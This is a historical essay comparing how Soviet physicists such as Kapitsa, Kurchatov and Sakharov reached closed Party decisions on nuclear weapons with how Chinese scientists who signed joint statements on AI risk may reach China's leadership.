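# Chinese AI scientists and Soviet academicians: access to closed decisions on weapons and AI

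## What is being compared, and how influence can be shown

From 1957, Soviet physicists met American and British colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons. They often agreed on technical matters, such as how well seismographs can detect an underground explosion, and sometimes on policy. In Moscow, a handful of Party leaders made the decisions on these matters and did not publish their deliberations.

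Something similar is now happening with artificial intelligence. Since 2023, prominent Chinese scientists and policy scholars have signed statements with foreign colleagues on the dangers of advanced AI. They include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu; and Xue Lan, a public policy scholar. All three work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Some of the signatories advise the Chinese state, where a small leadership makes decisions in private, as in the Soviet Union.

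Scientists from rival states can reach agreement in a few days of talks, but in both China and the Soviet Union the people who could act on it have decided in secret, with no duty to listen. Soviet policy did at times move to positions that scientists had discussed abroad: a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, and a halt to testing in 1985. Historians still disagree about how much the scientists influenced these changes. The Chinese record is much shorter, and a good deal of it comes from the government.

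Soviet nuclear weapons and Chinese AI also differ in who develops them. The Soviet state owned all its nuclear weapons and employed everyone who designed them, so a leader could stop testing by giving an order to the test sites. Chinese AI comes largely from companies and universities, so a decision to restrain it has to pass through regulators and firms before it changes work in the laboratory.

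### Access, consensus and epistemic communities

A scientist has access when his or her view can reach the people who decide, such as through a letter to the Party leader or a seat on a commission. A scientist can have access even if the leaders do not adopt the view. A closed decision is one that a few leaders make without publishing their deliberations.

A transnational consensus is a technical or policy conclusion that scientists from rival states reach together, outside official negotiations. Meetings that aim at one are often called track-two dialogues, in which unofficial experts talk, usually with their governments' knowledge. The Soviet examples should be read with some caution because the state chose and instructed its Pugwash delegates. A conclusion that a government has cleared in advance is weaker evidence of what its scientists believe.

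Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for the kind of group that might carry such a conclusion home. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether knowledge is valid, and a policy aim.

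This definition excludes interest groups and whole professions. An interest group may share values and an aim, but it will keep lobbying when the evidence turns against it, whereas members of an epistemic community would, according to Haas, withdraw from the debate. Members of a profession share methods but not a policy aim, so economists as a whole do not qualify, though Keynesians might. Haas wanted to explain experts' political influence, and he was explicit that their consensus need not be true.

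Haas's mechanism starts from uncertainty. Leaders who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their own interest is, so they turn to people who can explain how the thing works and what is likely to follow from each course of action. They do this most readily after a crisis or a failed policy. The experts' account then narrows the options leaders consider. If the experts win posts in ministries and advisory bodies, their view can outlast the first consultation. Haas expected the effect to be greatest where leaders regulate something for the first time and hold no strong views about it. That condition fits AI in the 2020s better than nuclear weapons in the 1970s, because by then every Soviet leader had dealt with nuclear weapons for decades.

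The best-known application to the Cold War is Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), which traced the idea of arms control to a group of American strategists, economists and physicists. Largely among themselves, they worked out theories of how two nuclear powers could limit their forces and make war less likely. The American government based its negotiations with Moscow on those ideas, which spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), systems for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. Adler's community was national and loose, made up of factions with some common ground against shared rivals.

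American experts could influence policy more easily than Soviet ones. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists Henry Kissinger, McGeorge Bundy and Jerome Wiesner among the participants in a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control around 1960. Within a year Bundy was President Kennedy's national security adviser and Wiesner his science adviser. A Soviet physicist who came to agree with Wiesner did not move into the leadership in this way and had to persuade someone who was already in it.

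In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complained that the concept had not evolved much since Haas and that most research had been limited to groups of scientists. Studies usually examined a single case, which is a poor test of influence because a reader cannot tell what would have happened without the experts.

It is an open question whether the signatories of the AI statements form an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Nuclear physicists on both sides could calculate a bomb's yield or the range at which a seismograph would detect its explosion, and they accepted the same calculations. Some AI researchers worry about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. They share this concern and a policy aim, but they agree less on what would count as proof that the danger is near.

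### Who decided and who advised

The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran much of the country's basic research through its own institutes. Its full members, called academicians, held the title for life and received a monthly stipend on top of their salaries, along with many comforts that ordinary citizens lacked. Members elected newcomers by secret ballot, which gave the Academy a little independence. In 1964 they voted down Nikolai Nuzhdin, an ally of the biologist Trofim Lysenko, although Lysenko had the support of Nikita Khrushchev, the Party leader. The physicist Andrei Sakharov remained an academician even after the state sent him into internal exile in 1980.

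The rank helped with access because a scientist kept it whatever post he held. An academician could write to a minister or to the Party leader with some hope that an aide would pass the letter on. Many of these physicists also had standing because they had built the bomb. From 1953 the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name was a cover, ran the design and production of nuclear weapons, and its leading scientists usually belonged to the Academy as well. The ministry gave them secret knowledge and contact with senior officials. But it also had an interest in continuing to make and test weapons, so it could oppose a scientist on its own staff who argued for restraint.

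The apparatus of the Party's Central Committee stood above the Academy and the ministries. Its departments followed science, foreign affairs and the arms industry, and its Secretariat approved foreign travel, among other things. The Politburo (called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966) was at the top and took the most important decisions under the Party's leader. A scientist could go up through these layers one at a time or try to reach the leader directly. Going layer by layer was slow, and someone at any layer could stop him.

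China copied much of this arrangement in the 1950s and has since added to it. Two academies matter for AI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded in 1949, runs research institutes as its Soviet model did. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, founded in 1994, is an advisory body made up mainly of its members. The state treats the title of academician in either academy as the highest honour in science and technology, and the title brings prestige, money for the holder's university, and invitations to expert panels. Both academies also send the government advisory reports under their members' names.

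Policy scholars mostly fall outside the two academies and need other routes to decision-makers. The premier appoints counsellors to the State Council, China's cabinet, and they may send proposals to government leaders. Ministries, including those for science and industry, convene expert committees when they draft plans and rules. Universities and think tanks write internal memoranda, and a leader who likes one may write a comment on it that officials then treat as an instruction. The Politburo and the State Council also hold study sessions, where an expert or official gives a prepared lecture.

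As in the Soviet Union, the Party stands above the government. Party commissions on science and technology, cyberspace and foreign affairs set the direction that ministries follow, and the Central Military Commission controls the armed forces. The Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee are at the top, under Xi Jinping. So a Chinese expert has more formal channels to officials than a Soviet physicist had, but most of them lead to the State Council and the ministries, which carry out AI policy more than they decide its largest questions.

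### The paradox of state strength

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has argued that outsiders can have more influence on security policy in a closed political system than in an open one. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) studied a transnational community of disarmament supporters, in which scientists were prominent, and Soviet policy on nuclear testing and strategic defences. He found that the community had considerable success in the 1980s. As the Soviet system opened up after 1989, its members became freer to promote their ideas but less able to get them carried out.

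He explains this by what he calls domestic structure, roughly how far a state concentrates power and how well society can organise against it. A centralised state has no independent legislature to lobby and no free press in which to embarrass a minister, and most people with a proposal never get near anyone who could adopt it. But if the leader adopts an idea, he can order it into effect, and opponents have few means of organising against him. A decentralised state offers many ways to reach decision-makers, but opponents can use them too.

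Evangelista's comparison with the United States shows how decentralisation works in practice. In 1986 American and Soviet scientists arranged to set up seismic stations in each other's countries to show that outsiders could monitor a test ban. Most senior American officials were unenthusiastic, but this seemed to matter little because mid-level and junior officials handled the requests under standing rules. Permission to export sensitive equipment was granted fairly smoothly, while visas for visiting Soviet scientists, normally expected to be routine, ran into trouble. In the Soviet Union, a project like this needed approval at the top.

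The other half of the evidence comes from the years after 1989. Deputies in the new Soviet legislature, mainly military officers, publicly supported continued nuclear testing as long as the United States refused to stop. American supporters of missile defence found Russian counterparts who agreed with them. Scientists who once had access to a leader now had to compete for influence. But much else changed in those years, including the leader and the country's borders, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of domestic structure as an experiment would.

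A leader who can quickly adopt a physicist's proposal to stop testing can as quickly adopt a general's proposal to resume, and a successor can reverse either decision, so the argument does not favour restraint. Timing also matters a great deal. Evangelista draws on the idea of a policy window, a period in which a new leader or a crisis makes a government willing to consider what it had ignored. Without one, the few channels for influencing a centralised state may stay closed.

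He also notes the converse, that a state which becomes more centralised should become more responsive to such outsiders, other things being equal and given a favourable window. Power in China has become more concentrated under Xi. If the argument applies to China, experts there should now find it harder to get a hearing at the top but see faster results on the rare occasions when they do.

In his 2023 lecture, Evangelista observed that respect for scientists had given them privileged access to the Soviet leadership, while American scientists had to compete with other groups. He asked whether Chinese scientists have such access, and whether China's leaders could carry out their recommendations against opposition within the security establishment, but he listed both under "more questions than answers". He did point out two differences. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and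 fell further behind from the 1970s, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to want limits, while China's has been growing relative to America's. Unofficial contacts between Americans and Chinese are also much more extensive than those between Americans and Soviets ever were, so what a Chinese scientist learns from talking to Americans is less rare.

### When leaders choose their experts

A decision that follows a scientist's advice may not result from it, because leaders may pick experts who suit them. For example, a general secretary who already wants to cut military spending might find a physicist who says that missile defence is futile and invite him to the Kremlin. The physicist might later remember persuading the leader, and to outsiders it would look as if he had.

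Haas described two schools of thought among his contributors about when leaders defer to experts. One, from the study of organisations, presumes that leaders under pressure defer to whoever can offer credible technical advice. The other, from the study of politics, presumes that they defer only to advice that serves ends they already have. Some leaders, he wrote, seek expert advice to legitimate a policy they want for political reasons, and can blame the experts if it goes wrong. He replied that experts called in for such reasons sometimes impose their own views, and may take the policy in a direction the leader did not intend.

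I find this reply, on its own, too weak to settle much; it establishes a possibility.

A few signs help distinguish persuasion from selection. Persuasion is more plausible if the scientist held the view for years before the leader showed any sympathy for it, and the leader's position changed soon after they met. It is also more plausible if the decision contains technical detail that the leader could hardly have thought of alone. Cases in which the same scientist gave unwelcome advice are especially useful, because if the leader heeds only welcome advice, the scientist probably has little influence of his own.

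A leader can choose an expert whose answers he expects to like and still be influenced by them. He may be inclined towards restraint without knowing what form it could take or whether the other side could cheat. An expert who answers those questions affects the outcome.

### Four questions for each case

Haas called the research needed to show influence "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the members of a community, establishes what they believed, follows their activities, and shows their effect on decision-makers at particular times. The researcher also has to ask which other outcomes were credible, and what else could account for what the leaders did. For scientists and closed decisions, this comes down to four questions:

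1. What did the scientists agree on with colleagues abroad?
2. By what route did that view reach the leaders?
3. What did the leaders decide?
4. What else could explain the decision?

A match between an agreement abroad and a decision at home does not by itself show that one influenced the other. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, came close to treating such matches as proof in a draft memorandum of September 1972, which Evangelista found in the Academy's archive. Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with a part in six agreements, among them the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM treaty. He was reporting to the Academy's governing body on fifteen years of a movement in which he had been active, so he had reason to present it as a success. The memorandum is better evidence of how ideas from the meetings could reach the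 government. In it he described the meetings as a place where knowledgeable people talked and could then "unofficially inform" the government bodies that dealt with the same problems.

Identifying the decision also takes care, because governments announce things they do not do, and refusals count as decisions. A study that looked only at treaties would leave out the refusals and find scientists on the winning side every time.

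The Soviet cases have many other possible explanations. By the early 1970s the two sides had reached rough parity in nuclear forces, which made limits acceptable to both. The arms race was expensive, and memories of the Second World War made people fear another. Evangelista's lecture names all of these, along with linkage, the practice of tying arms control to other disputes such as Vietnam, Afghanistan or human rights. Others credit American pressure. In a review of *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista's book on the subject, Abrams (2001) summarised the popular version of this view, in which Ronald Reagan's military spending and his plan for a missile shield in space drove the Soviet Union towards bankruptcy and so caused Mikhail Gorbachev's change of course. Abrams rejected that account and praised the book for weighing the activists' role against the alternatives in each period.

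Rival explanations can sometimes be tested directly. Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, held that Moscow came to accept inspections on Soviet territory because it expected to learn more from inspections than the Americans would. Evangelista answered that the most significant Soviet openings, visits by Americans to a disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk and to laser research sites, were unilateral. Soviet inspectors saw nothing in return, so Nitze's motive cannot explain those visits. This rules out one alternative but not others, which is about as much as this kind of evidence usually allows.

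### What the records contain

Soviet archives opened in part after 1991, and their records can let a historian trace a foreign scientist's proposal to a senior Party body. Evangelista cites a letter of 5 January 1960 in which Joseph Rotblat, a founder of the Pugwash movement, proposed a meeting in Geneva to help resolve technical disagreements in the official test-ban talks. On 26 January the Academy's president and a colleague asked the Central Committee for permission to send a delegation. The Secretariat had the matter on its agenda on 23 February, as item 16.

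Memoirs and interviews fill some of the gaps. Gorbachev's foreign-policy aide Anatoly Chernyaev published an account based on his diaries, and the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, gave Evangelista an interview in 1992. Such witnesses knew how events had turned out, and several had reason to exaggerate their role. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko wrote a joint memoir in which they objected to some of the concessions that the scientists favoured. Testimony from such opponents is a useful check, because they have no motive to flatter the scientists when they confirm that Gorbachev listened to them. Much of the military's record remains closed, so the generals' advice may look less important than it was.

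In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista used this mixture to conclude that transnational groups "at times" played a crucial role in Soviet policy by supplying information and ideas to a closed society. The qualification matters because the years he covered, from Khrushchev to Boris Yeltsin, include long stretches in which the scientists had no success.

Nothing comparable exists for China's decisions on AI. The Politburo's papers are closed to outside researchers, and no member of the present leadership has published a candid memoir. The available sources are mostly official summaries, the biographies that universities and academies post about their staff, and interviews that Chinese experts give knowing that officials may read them. The summary of a study session typically names the topic and the lecturer and reports at length what the leader said. It omits any disagreement and rarely shows whether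 the lecturer told the leaders anything they did not already believe. A biography may list a post as government adviser without showing how often the government asked for advice.

This unevenness can mislead in two directions. Soviet scientists may look more influential than Chinese ones only because their letters were preserved and later opened to historians. A Chinese expert's list of advisory posts can be mistaken for evidence of influence when it shows only access. The Soviet cases also have known outcomes, while Chinese policy on AI is still developing.

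Published wording can partly substitute for the missing files. If a phrase appears in a joint statement by Chinese and foreign scientists, and some months later in a Chinese regulation or a leader's speech, the government may have adopted it from the scientists. But an expert who sits on a ministry's drafting committee may also use official language abroad before the government publishes it, so dates alone will not always show where a phrase originated.

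## Kapitsa's letters to Soviet leaders

Pyotr Kapitsa (1894–1984) wrote to Soviet leaders from the mid-1930s until 1980 and kept the letters on file. He specialized in low-temperature physics and spent only about four months in the nuclear weapons project, so he got most of what he received from the leadership through his scientific reputation and his usefulness to industry. His assistant Pavel Rubinin published 155 of the letters in Moscow in 1989. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, used these and unpublished papers to trace the results of many of the letters. The historian David Holloway reviewed Rubinin's volume for The New York Review of Books in 1990 and read some of the most important letters differently.

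### Detention in 1934

Kapitsa went to England in 1921 with Abram Ioffe, then the most prominent Russian physicist, and stayed to work under Ernest Rutherford at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. He built machines for producing very strong magnetic fields and very low temperatures. The Royal Society elected him a fellow in 1929, and in 1933 Cambridge opened the Mond Laboratory for his work. He remained a Soviet citizen and from 1926 visited home almost every year. In September 1934, at the end of one of these visits, officials told him he could not leave.

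Khrushchev later recalled that Stalin had made the decision himself. Kozhevnikov found no document to confirm this, but the officials who handled the case behaved as though someone above them had settled it. They may have feared that Kapitsa would follow the physicist George Gamow, who had recently decided to stay in the West. They told him that Soviet industry needed his advice.

Rutherford and other foreign physicists pleaded unsuccessfully for his release. Kapitsa argued that he could do no research without his equipment, and the government gave way on this. It founded the Institute of Physical Problems in Moscow with him as director, and paid Cambridge £30,000 for the apparatus, according to Josephson's biographical entry *Kapitsa (or Kapitza), Petr Leonidovich*. By the autumn of 1936 he was working again. About a year later he discovered superfluidity, the frictionless flow of liquid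 helium near absolute zero, which won him a Nobel Prize in 1978.

### How he wrote

The Soviet authorities encouraged citizens to write to newspapers and officials with practical suggestions, as long as they did not condemn the system, but people of Kapitsa's rank seldom wrote such letters. Kapitsa did so because he thought the Academy's governing Presidium was too timid or indifferent to raise important matters with the leadership. He began with Valery Mezhlauk, a deputy premier, and Vyacheslav Molotov, the premier, and first wrote to Stalin in December 1935. Kozhevnikov counted forty-five letters to Stalin and roughly fifty each to Molotov, Mezhlauk and Georgy Malenkov, who supervised new military technology during the war.

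Many of Kapitsa's letters were rude. In April 1936, when builders had fallen behind on his institute, he told Mezhlauk that the government was like a man who takes his neighbour's violin and spends two years hammering nails with it. Kozhevnikov doubts that Stalin's ministers would have tolerated this from anyone else. He thinks they treated Kapitsa, after thirteen years abroad, as a sort of foreigner who did not know Soviet manners, and that Kapitsa may have encouraged this deliberately. The title of academician explains less of their tolerance, because Kapitsa was only a corresponding member of the Academy, one grade lower, until 1939, and by then he had already helped to get a colleague out of prison.

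Kapitsa rarely received a written answer. Stalin replied once, in April 1946, and the two men never met. But Malenkov told Kapitsa in 1950 that Stalin read all of Kapitsa's letters, even those addressed to Malenkov. So Kapitsa had access for some fifteen years, and the results depended a good deal on what he asked for.

### Prisoners and oxygen

In February 1937 the police arrested Vladimir Fock, a theoretical physicist at Leningrad University. Kapitsa wrote to Mezhlauk and Stalin, and Fock was free within days.

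Lev Landau's release took longer. He was the leading theorist at Kapitsa's institute when the police arrested him in April 1938, and Kapitsa wrote to Stalin the same day. Kapitsa said he found it hard to believe that Landau had done anything dishonest, but he conceded that a guilty man should answer for his crimes however talented he was, and asked only that Stalin have the case handled with great care. He also described Landau as a bully and a tease who had made many enemies, which, Holloway points out, gave Stalin an innocent explanation for any denunciations. Stalin did nothing, so a year later Kapitsa made a more practical argument to Molotov. He wrote that he had observed strange behaviour in liquid helium and needed Landau to explain it. The NKVD, the secret police, called Kapitsa in to write a letter vouching for Landau's behaviour, and then released Landau.

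Lavrenty Beria had also taken over the NKVD between the two letters, in the autumn of 1938. As a new police chief, he could free a man his predecessor had arrested without admitting a mistake of his own. Still, the release came in the same month as the second letter, and the police made it conditional on Kapitsa's guarantee. The evidence that Kapitsa made the difference is more direct here than for most of his other successes.

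In 1940 Kapitsa asked Molotov to let Ivan Obreimov, the founding director of a physics institute in Kharkov, do research again after two years in prison camps. The authorities released Obreimov in 1941. Other appeals failed. When Kapitsa defended the mathematician Nikolai Luzin, whom *Pravda* had accused of deferring to the West, Molotov sent the letter back marked as not needed. In 1937 Kapitsa protested in vain against Lysenko's ideological attacks on the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov. Granting either request would have meant calling off a political campaign, which was harder than releasing one prisoner. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Kapitsa also failed to save the astronomer Boris Gerasimovich and several physicists in much the same position as Fock.

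Kapitsa was most successful when he asked for the means to make something the state wanted. In the late 1930s he invented a cheaper way to produce liquid oxygen, which the army and heavy industry needed, but factories were slow to build his machines. In April 1943 he proposed to Molotov a separate agency answering directly to the government, and then complained to Stalin about the existing agency. Within a month the state had created the new agency, Glavkislorod, with Kapitsa as its head. This fits Evangelista's claim that centralised states act quickly once a leader likes an idea.

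### The bomb committee

In August 1945, after the destruction of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a Special Committee under Beria to build a Soviet atomic bomb as fast as possible. Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, were the only scientists among its nine members.

On 3 October Kapitsa wrote to Stalin to complain of Beria's rudeness. He argued that emperors had once had a patriarch beside them because the church was then the bearer of culture, and that scientists ought now to hold that place and men like Beria should learn to respect them. Since this was not yet possible, he asked to leave both the project and Glavkislorod, but Stalin did not answer.

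His second letter, of 25 November, was about the project itself. Kapitsa thought it was copying the Americans when a cheaper and quicker route might exist. He wanted a two-year plan and effort concentrated in one direction, and he wanted administrators' orders to take effect only once a scientist had signed them. He compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He again asked to leave the committee, and added that he wanted Beria to see the letter.

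Stalin could free a prisoner or pay for a laboratory without changing much else, but here Kapitsa was asking him to give scientists a veto inside his most important weapons programme and to curb the man he had put in charge of it. Stalin accepted only Kapitsa's request to resign, in December. The project kept pursuing several methods at once, including two types of reactor and both uranium separation and plutonium. It produced a working bomb in 1949, so Stalin had little reason to regret ignoring the advice.

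In his letters, Kapitsa objected to how Beria ran the bomb project, and he wanted the bomb sooner and at lower cost. The letters do not support the later belief among Western admirers that he had refused to work on nuclear weapons for moral reasons. Holloway traces that story in part to Beria, who spread a rumour that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and did not want to build the bomb.

It is less certain whether he really wanted to leave. Holloway takes the two requests more or less at face value. Kozhevnikov suspects that the resignation was a threat and that Kapitsa was bidding to lead the project himself. He cites Kapitsa's complaint that he felt responsible for everything "and yet I have no power to do things my way". He also notes that Kapitsa stopped asking to leave Glavkislorod once he was off the committee. The second point seems stronger to me, since a man who wanted only to return to research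 would have had good reason to give up both jobs.

### Dismissal and return

Stalin's one reply, dated 4 April 1946, was friendly. He said he found much to learn from the letters and was thinking of meeting Kapitsa. In Holloway's account, the prospect alarmed Beria, who asked Stalin for permission to arrest him. Stalin refused: "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him."

Kapitsa's removal took the form of a technical inquiry. A commission examined his newest oxygen machine in April and found only slight defects. In May the government told it to review all of Glavkislorod's work and added members, including three engineers whom Kapitsa regarded as opponents. In June the enlarged commission reported that German machines were much more economical. In August Stalin signed a decree dismissing Kapitsa from his institute, and he also lost his post at Glavkislorod. Kozhevnikov found no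 document proving that Beria arranged his removal, though he thinks it likely. Factories in the Soviet Union and abroad later adopted Kapitsa's method widely, and in 1958 the government formally withdrew the commission's findings.

Kapitsa moved to his country house near Moscow and built a small laboratory there. Josephson calls this effectively house arrest, but Kapitsa went on teaching at Moscow University until about the beginning of 1950, when he lost the post after missing a celebration of Stalin's seventieth birthday. While in disgrace, he kept writing to Stalin and Malenkov and tried to interest them in the military uses of his new research. One of his projects was a directed energy beam for shooting down aircraft and missiles. He later discussed limits on missile defence with Americans.

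Kapitsa recovered his position only after the leadership changed. Stalin died in March 1953, and that summer his successors arrested Beria. On 22 July Kapitsa wrote to Malenkov, by then premier, asking for his former status back. In August the Academy officially recognized the laboratory at his country house, and in January 1955 he became director of his institute again. According to Josephson, Landau also led the country's foremost physicists in appealing to Malenkov on Kapitsa's behalf.

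Kapitsa also wrote to Khrushchev, more confidently than he had to Stalin. His letters to Khrushchev and later leaders dealt with censorship, the pollution of Lake Baikal, the danger of accidents at nuclear power stations and the poor organisation of research. Josephson judges that little came of his ideas on organising research.

### Pugwash and the travel ban

Khrushchev's government restored Kapitsa's institute but did not let him leave the country. He first went abroad again in May 1965, to receive a medal in Denmark. He returned to England in 1966, for the first time in thirty-two years, and visited the United States in 1969, according to a 1978 press profile in the Papers Past archive, *Soviet Nobel-winner has never toed the line*. The travel ban kept him from attending any Pugwash conference abroad during the movement's first eight years, when the 1963 test ban was negotiated.

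Josephson writes that Kapitsa contributed regularly to Pugwash discussions of arms control, but gives no particulars. The National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, an American record of a meeting in Moscow in December 1967, gives more detail. The Soviet Pugwash group hosted the talks, which covered missile defence, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Vietnam. Jerome Wiesner described his idea of a minimum deterrent, at one time a force of one or two hundred missiles on each side. Kapitsa asked whether the United States would really sign such an agreement when it had stayed out of the convention against chemical weapons. Wiesner answered that nobody could inspect for chemical and biological weapons, and that inspection was the key.

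Kapitsa also asked a good question about American worries over reports that the Soviet Union was developing mobile land-based missiles. He said the Americans had for years praised their own Polaris submarines because an enemy could not destroy them in a first attack, which left them able to retaliate. He asked whether mobile missiles did not belong in the same category. George Rathjens, an American defence analyst, replied that submarines were large and outsiders could count them as they were built, while mobile missiles were harder to see. Mobile missiles could therefore make a treaty difficult to verify even if they were safe from attack.

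Kapitsa called Vietnam a great gulf between the two sides. On the third day he raised it again with a long comparison to Napoleon's occupation of Moscow, until some of his Soviet colleagues smiled and told him that he did not know his history.

Kapitsa was probably not the main channel from this meeting to the leadership. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists him as an institute director. Alexander Shchukin, deputy chief of the commission that oversaw the arms industry, also took part, and a colonel general from the General Staff was among the observers. Neither Kozhevnikov nor Holloway mentions any letter in which Kapitsa asked a leader to accept a limit on nuclear weapons, or any role for him in a treaty. He is easy to confuse with his son Sergei, also a physicist, who travelled to the United States with Velikhov in the 1980s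 for a discussion of nuclear winter, according to an article in Physics Today.

### Appeals for Sakharov and Orlov

*Pyotr Kapitza, octogenarian dissident* (Spruch, 1979) describes a Pugwash conference at which four of the five Soviet academicians present signed a condemnation of Sakharov for his political statements. Kapitsa, the fifth, refused. He had joined Sakharov and others in a 1966 letter warning the leadership against rehabilitating Stalin, but in Kozhevnikov's judgement he did not share Sakharov's opinions; he was defending a scientist's right to go on working.

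He did this inside the Academy too. When its Presidium discussed expelling Sakharov, Kapitsa is said to have reminded the members that Einstein had left the Prussian Academy under duress after the Nazis came to power. Josephson, who attributes the story to several sources, says this ended the talk of expulsion. Sakharov did keep his title, but the story deserves some caution because it flatters Kapitsa, who was famous.

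In November 1980 Kapitsa wrote to Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, on behalf of Sakharov, who was in internal exile, and the imprisoned physicist Yuri Orlov. He argued, much as he had for Landau, that the state should not judge people of great talent in the same way as everyone else, and that it should let Sakharov continue his scientific work. Neither man was free when Kapitsa died in April 1984. Like the requests that Stalin and Molotov had granted in the 1930s, this one concerned individuals, but granting it would have been riskier for Andropov. Landau had returned to the theory of liquid helium after his release, while Sakharov could be expected to resume criticising the government in public.

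## Kurchatov, Sakharov and the nuclear test ban, 1954–1963

Kapitsa left the bomb project after a few months, but Igor Kurchatov directed its scientific work from 1943 until he died in 1960. Andrei Sakharov joined in 1948 and supplied the main idea for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. The Academy elected him a full member in 1953, when he was thirty-two. Both men could appeal to the Party leader in person. They did so several times between 1954 and 1963 to urge restraint, but he usually refused.

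They owed this standing to their work on weapons. In December 1952, after a Soviet newspaper attacked Einstein's physics as reactionary, eleven physicists, including Sakharov, wrote to Beria that nuclear technology depended on that physics. No purge of physics followed, according to *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing* on the biographical site sakharov.space. But secret work also cut Sakharov off from foreign colleagues. Although he had better access to the leadership than most Soviet delegates to the Pugwash conferences, the leadership refused to let him take part, and he attended his first conference only in 1988.

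Most of the evidence about Sakharov's appeals comes from his *Memoirs* (1990), though there is also a document for the first episode. Holloway, who used the *Memoirs* for his history of the Soviet bomb, warned in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) that memoirists from the bomb project tend to be vague about dates and to exaggerate their own roles.

### The article of March 1954

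On 1 April 1954 Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, sent Khrushchev a draft article he had helped write with Kurchatov and three other senior scientists of the project, Abram Alikhanov, Isaak Kikoin and Alexander Vinogradov. He sent copies to Malenkov and Molotov, who then shared the leadership with Khrushchev, and suggested publishing the article under the names of scientists who were well known abroad and had no part in weapons work. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok described the text in a Wilson Center bulletin, from the copy in the Central Committee's archive.

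On its face the article was a reply to President Eisenhower's proposal of December 1953 that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international pool for peaceful use. The four scientists objected that power stations also make plutonium, so spreading reactors would spread the means of making bombs. They also warned that a single hydrogen bomb could destroy every building within ten to fifteen kilometres, that defence was practically impossible, and that about a hundred explosions would make life impossible over the whole globe. They called for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy.

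Smirnov and Zubok call this "in essence, a pacifist position". Soviet diplomats had been calling for the prohibition of atomic weapons since 1946, so the demand for a ban was not especially daring. But the premise that a world war could end all life, and so have no winner, departed from the Party's doctrine that socialism would win any such war.

They also seem to have overstated the danger. Four years later Sakharov estimated about ten thousand victims of worldwide fallout for each megaton exploded. At that rate, a hundred five-megaton bombs would cause five million cases over thousands of years. Even with the people killed by blast, fire and heavy local fallout added, the result would be a catastrophe but far from extinction.

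Malenkov, the premier, had already said something similar in public, warning in an election speech on 12 March that war with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilisation. TIME's *Facing the Facts* noted that this was news to Russians, whose leaders had told them for years that a new war would destroy only capitalism.

The finished article cannot have prompted the speech, because it mentions two American hydrogen bomb tests that spring and the second took place on 27 March, after Malenkov spoke. Smirnov and Zubok think Malyshev or Kurchatov had probably told Malenkov the substance earlier, but they cite no document for this. Malenkov also had a more immediate source, the news on 11 March that an American test in the Pacific had forced unplanned evacuations from nearby atolls. The explosion, code-named Bravo, had yielded fifteen megatons, three times what its designers predicted.

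After Khrushchev and Molotov attacked him at a Central Committee meeting in April 1954, Malenkov announced that any atomic attack by the West would end in the collapse of capitalism. One or both of his rivals presumably also vetoed the article. In January 1955, shortly before Malenkov lost the premiership, Khrushchev called his earlier warning "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if everyone was going to perish, and suggested issuing people with coffins instead.

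Yet Molotov had found part of the article useful. That spring he put its arguments against Eisenhower's plan into the formal Soviet reply to Washington. Within weeks, the government had adopted the technical points that supported its position, but it left the warning the scientists cared most about in the files.

Khrushchev accepted the warning about nuclear war once Malenkov was no longer a rival. In 1956 the Twentieth Party Congress dropped the thesis that another world war was inevitable. Smirnov and Zubok give the weapons designers, and Kurchatov above all, a "critical role" in this change. The claim is reasonable, because the scientists had put the argument to Khrushchev in writing two years before he adopted it. But he also learned from others, including Marshal Georgy Zhukov. In 1954 Zhukov supervised an exercise in which 44,000 soldiers staged a mock battle just after a real atomic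 explosion, and in 1955 he told Eisenhower that he favoured getting rid of nuclear weapons. Khrushchev may also have believed the warning all along and attacked it only to hurt Malenkov. Smirnov and Zubok leave that possibility open, because the record of the April meeting was still closed when they wrote.

### Counting the victims of fallout

In 1957 Kurchatov asked Sakharov to write about the "clean bomb", a weapon that American designers hoped would produce little radioactive debris. Edward Teller, the best known of them, had used the idea to turn Eisenhower against a test ban. That December, the Soviet physicist Ovsei Leipunsky pointed out that even a pure fusion bomb releases neutrons. These turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which stays radioactive for thousands of years and enters every living thing. In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*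 (1958), Sakharov calculated how many people this would harm.

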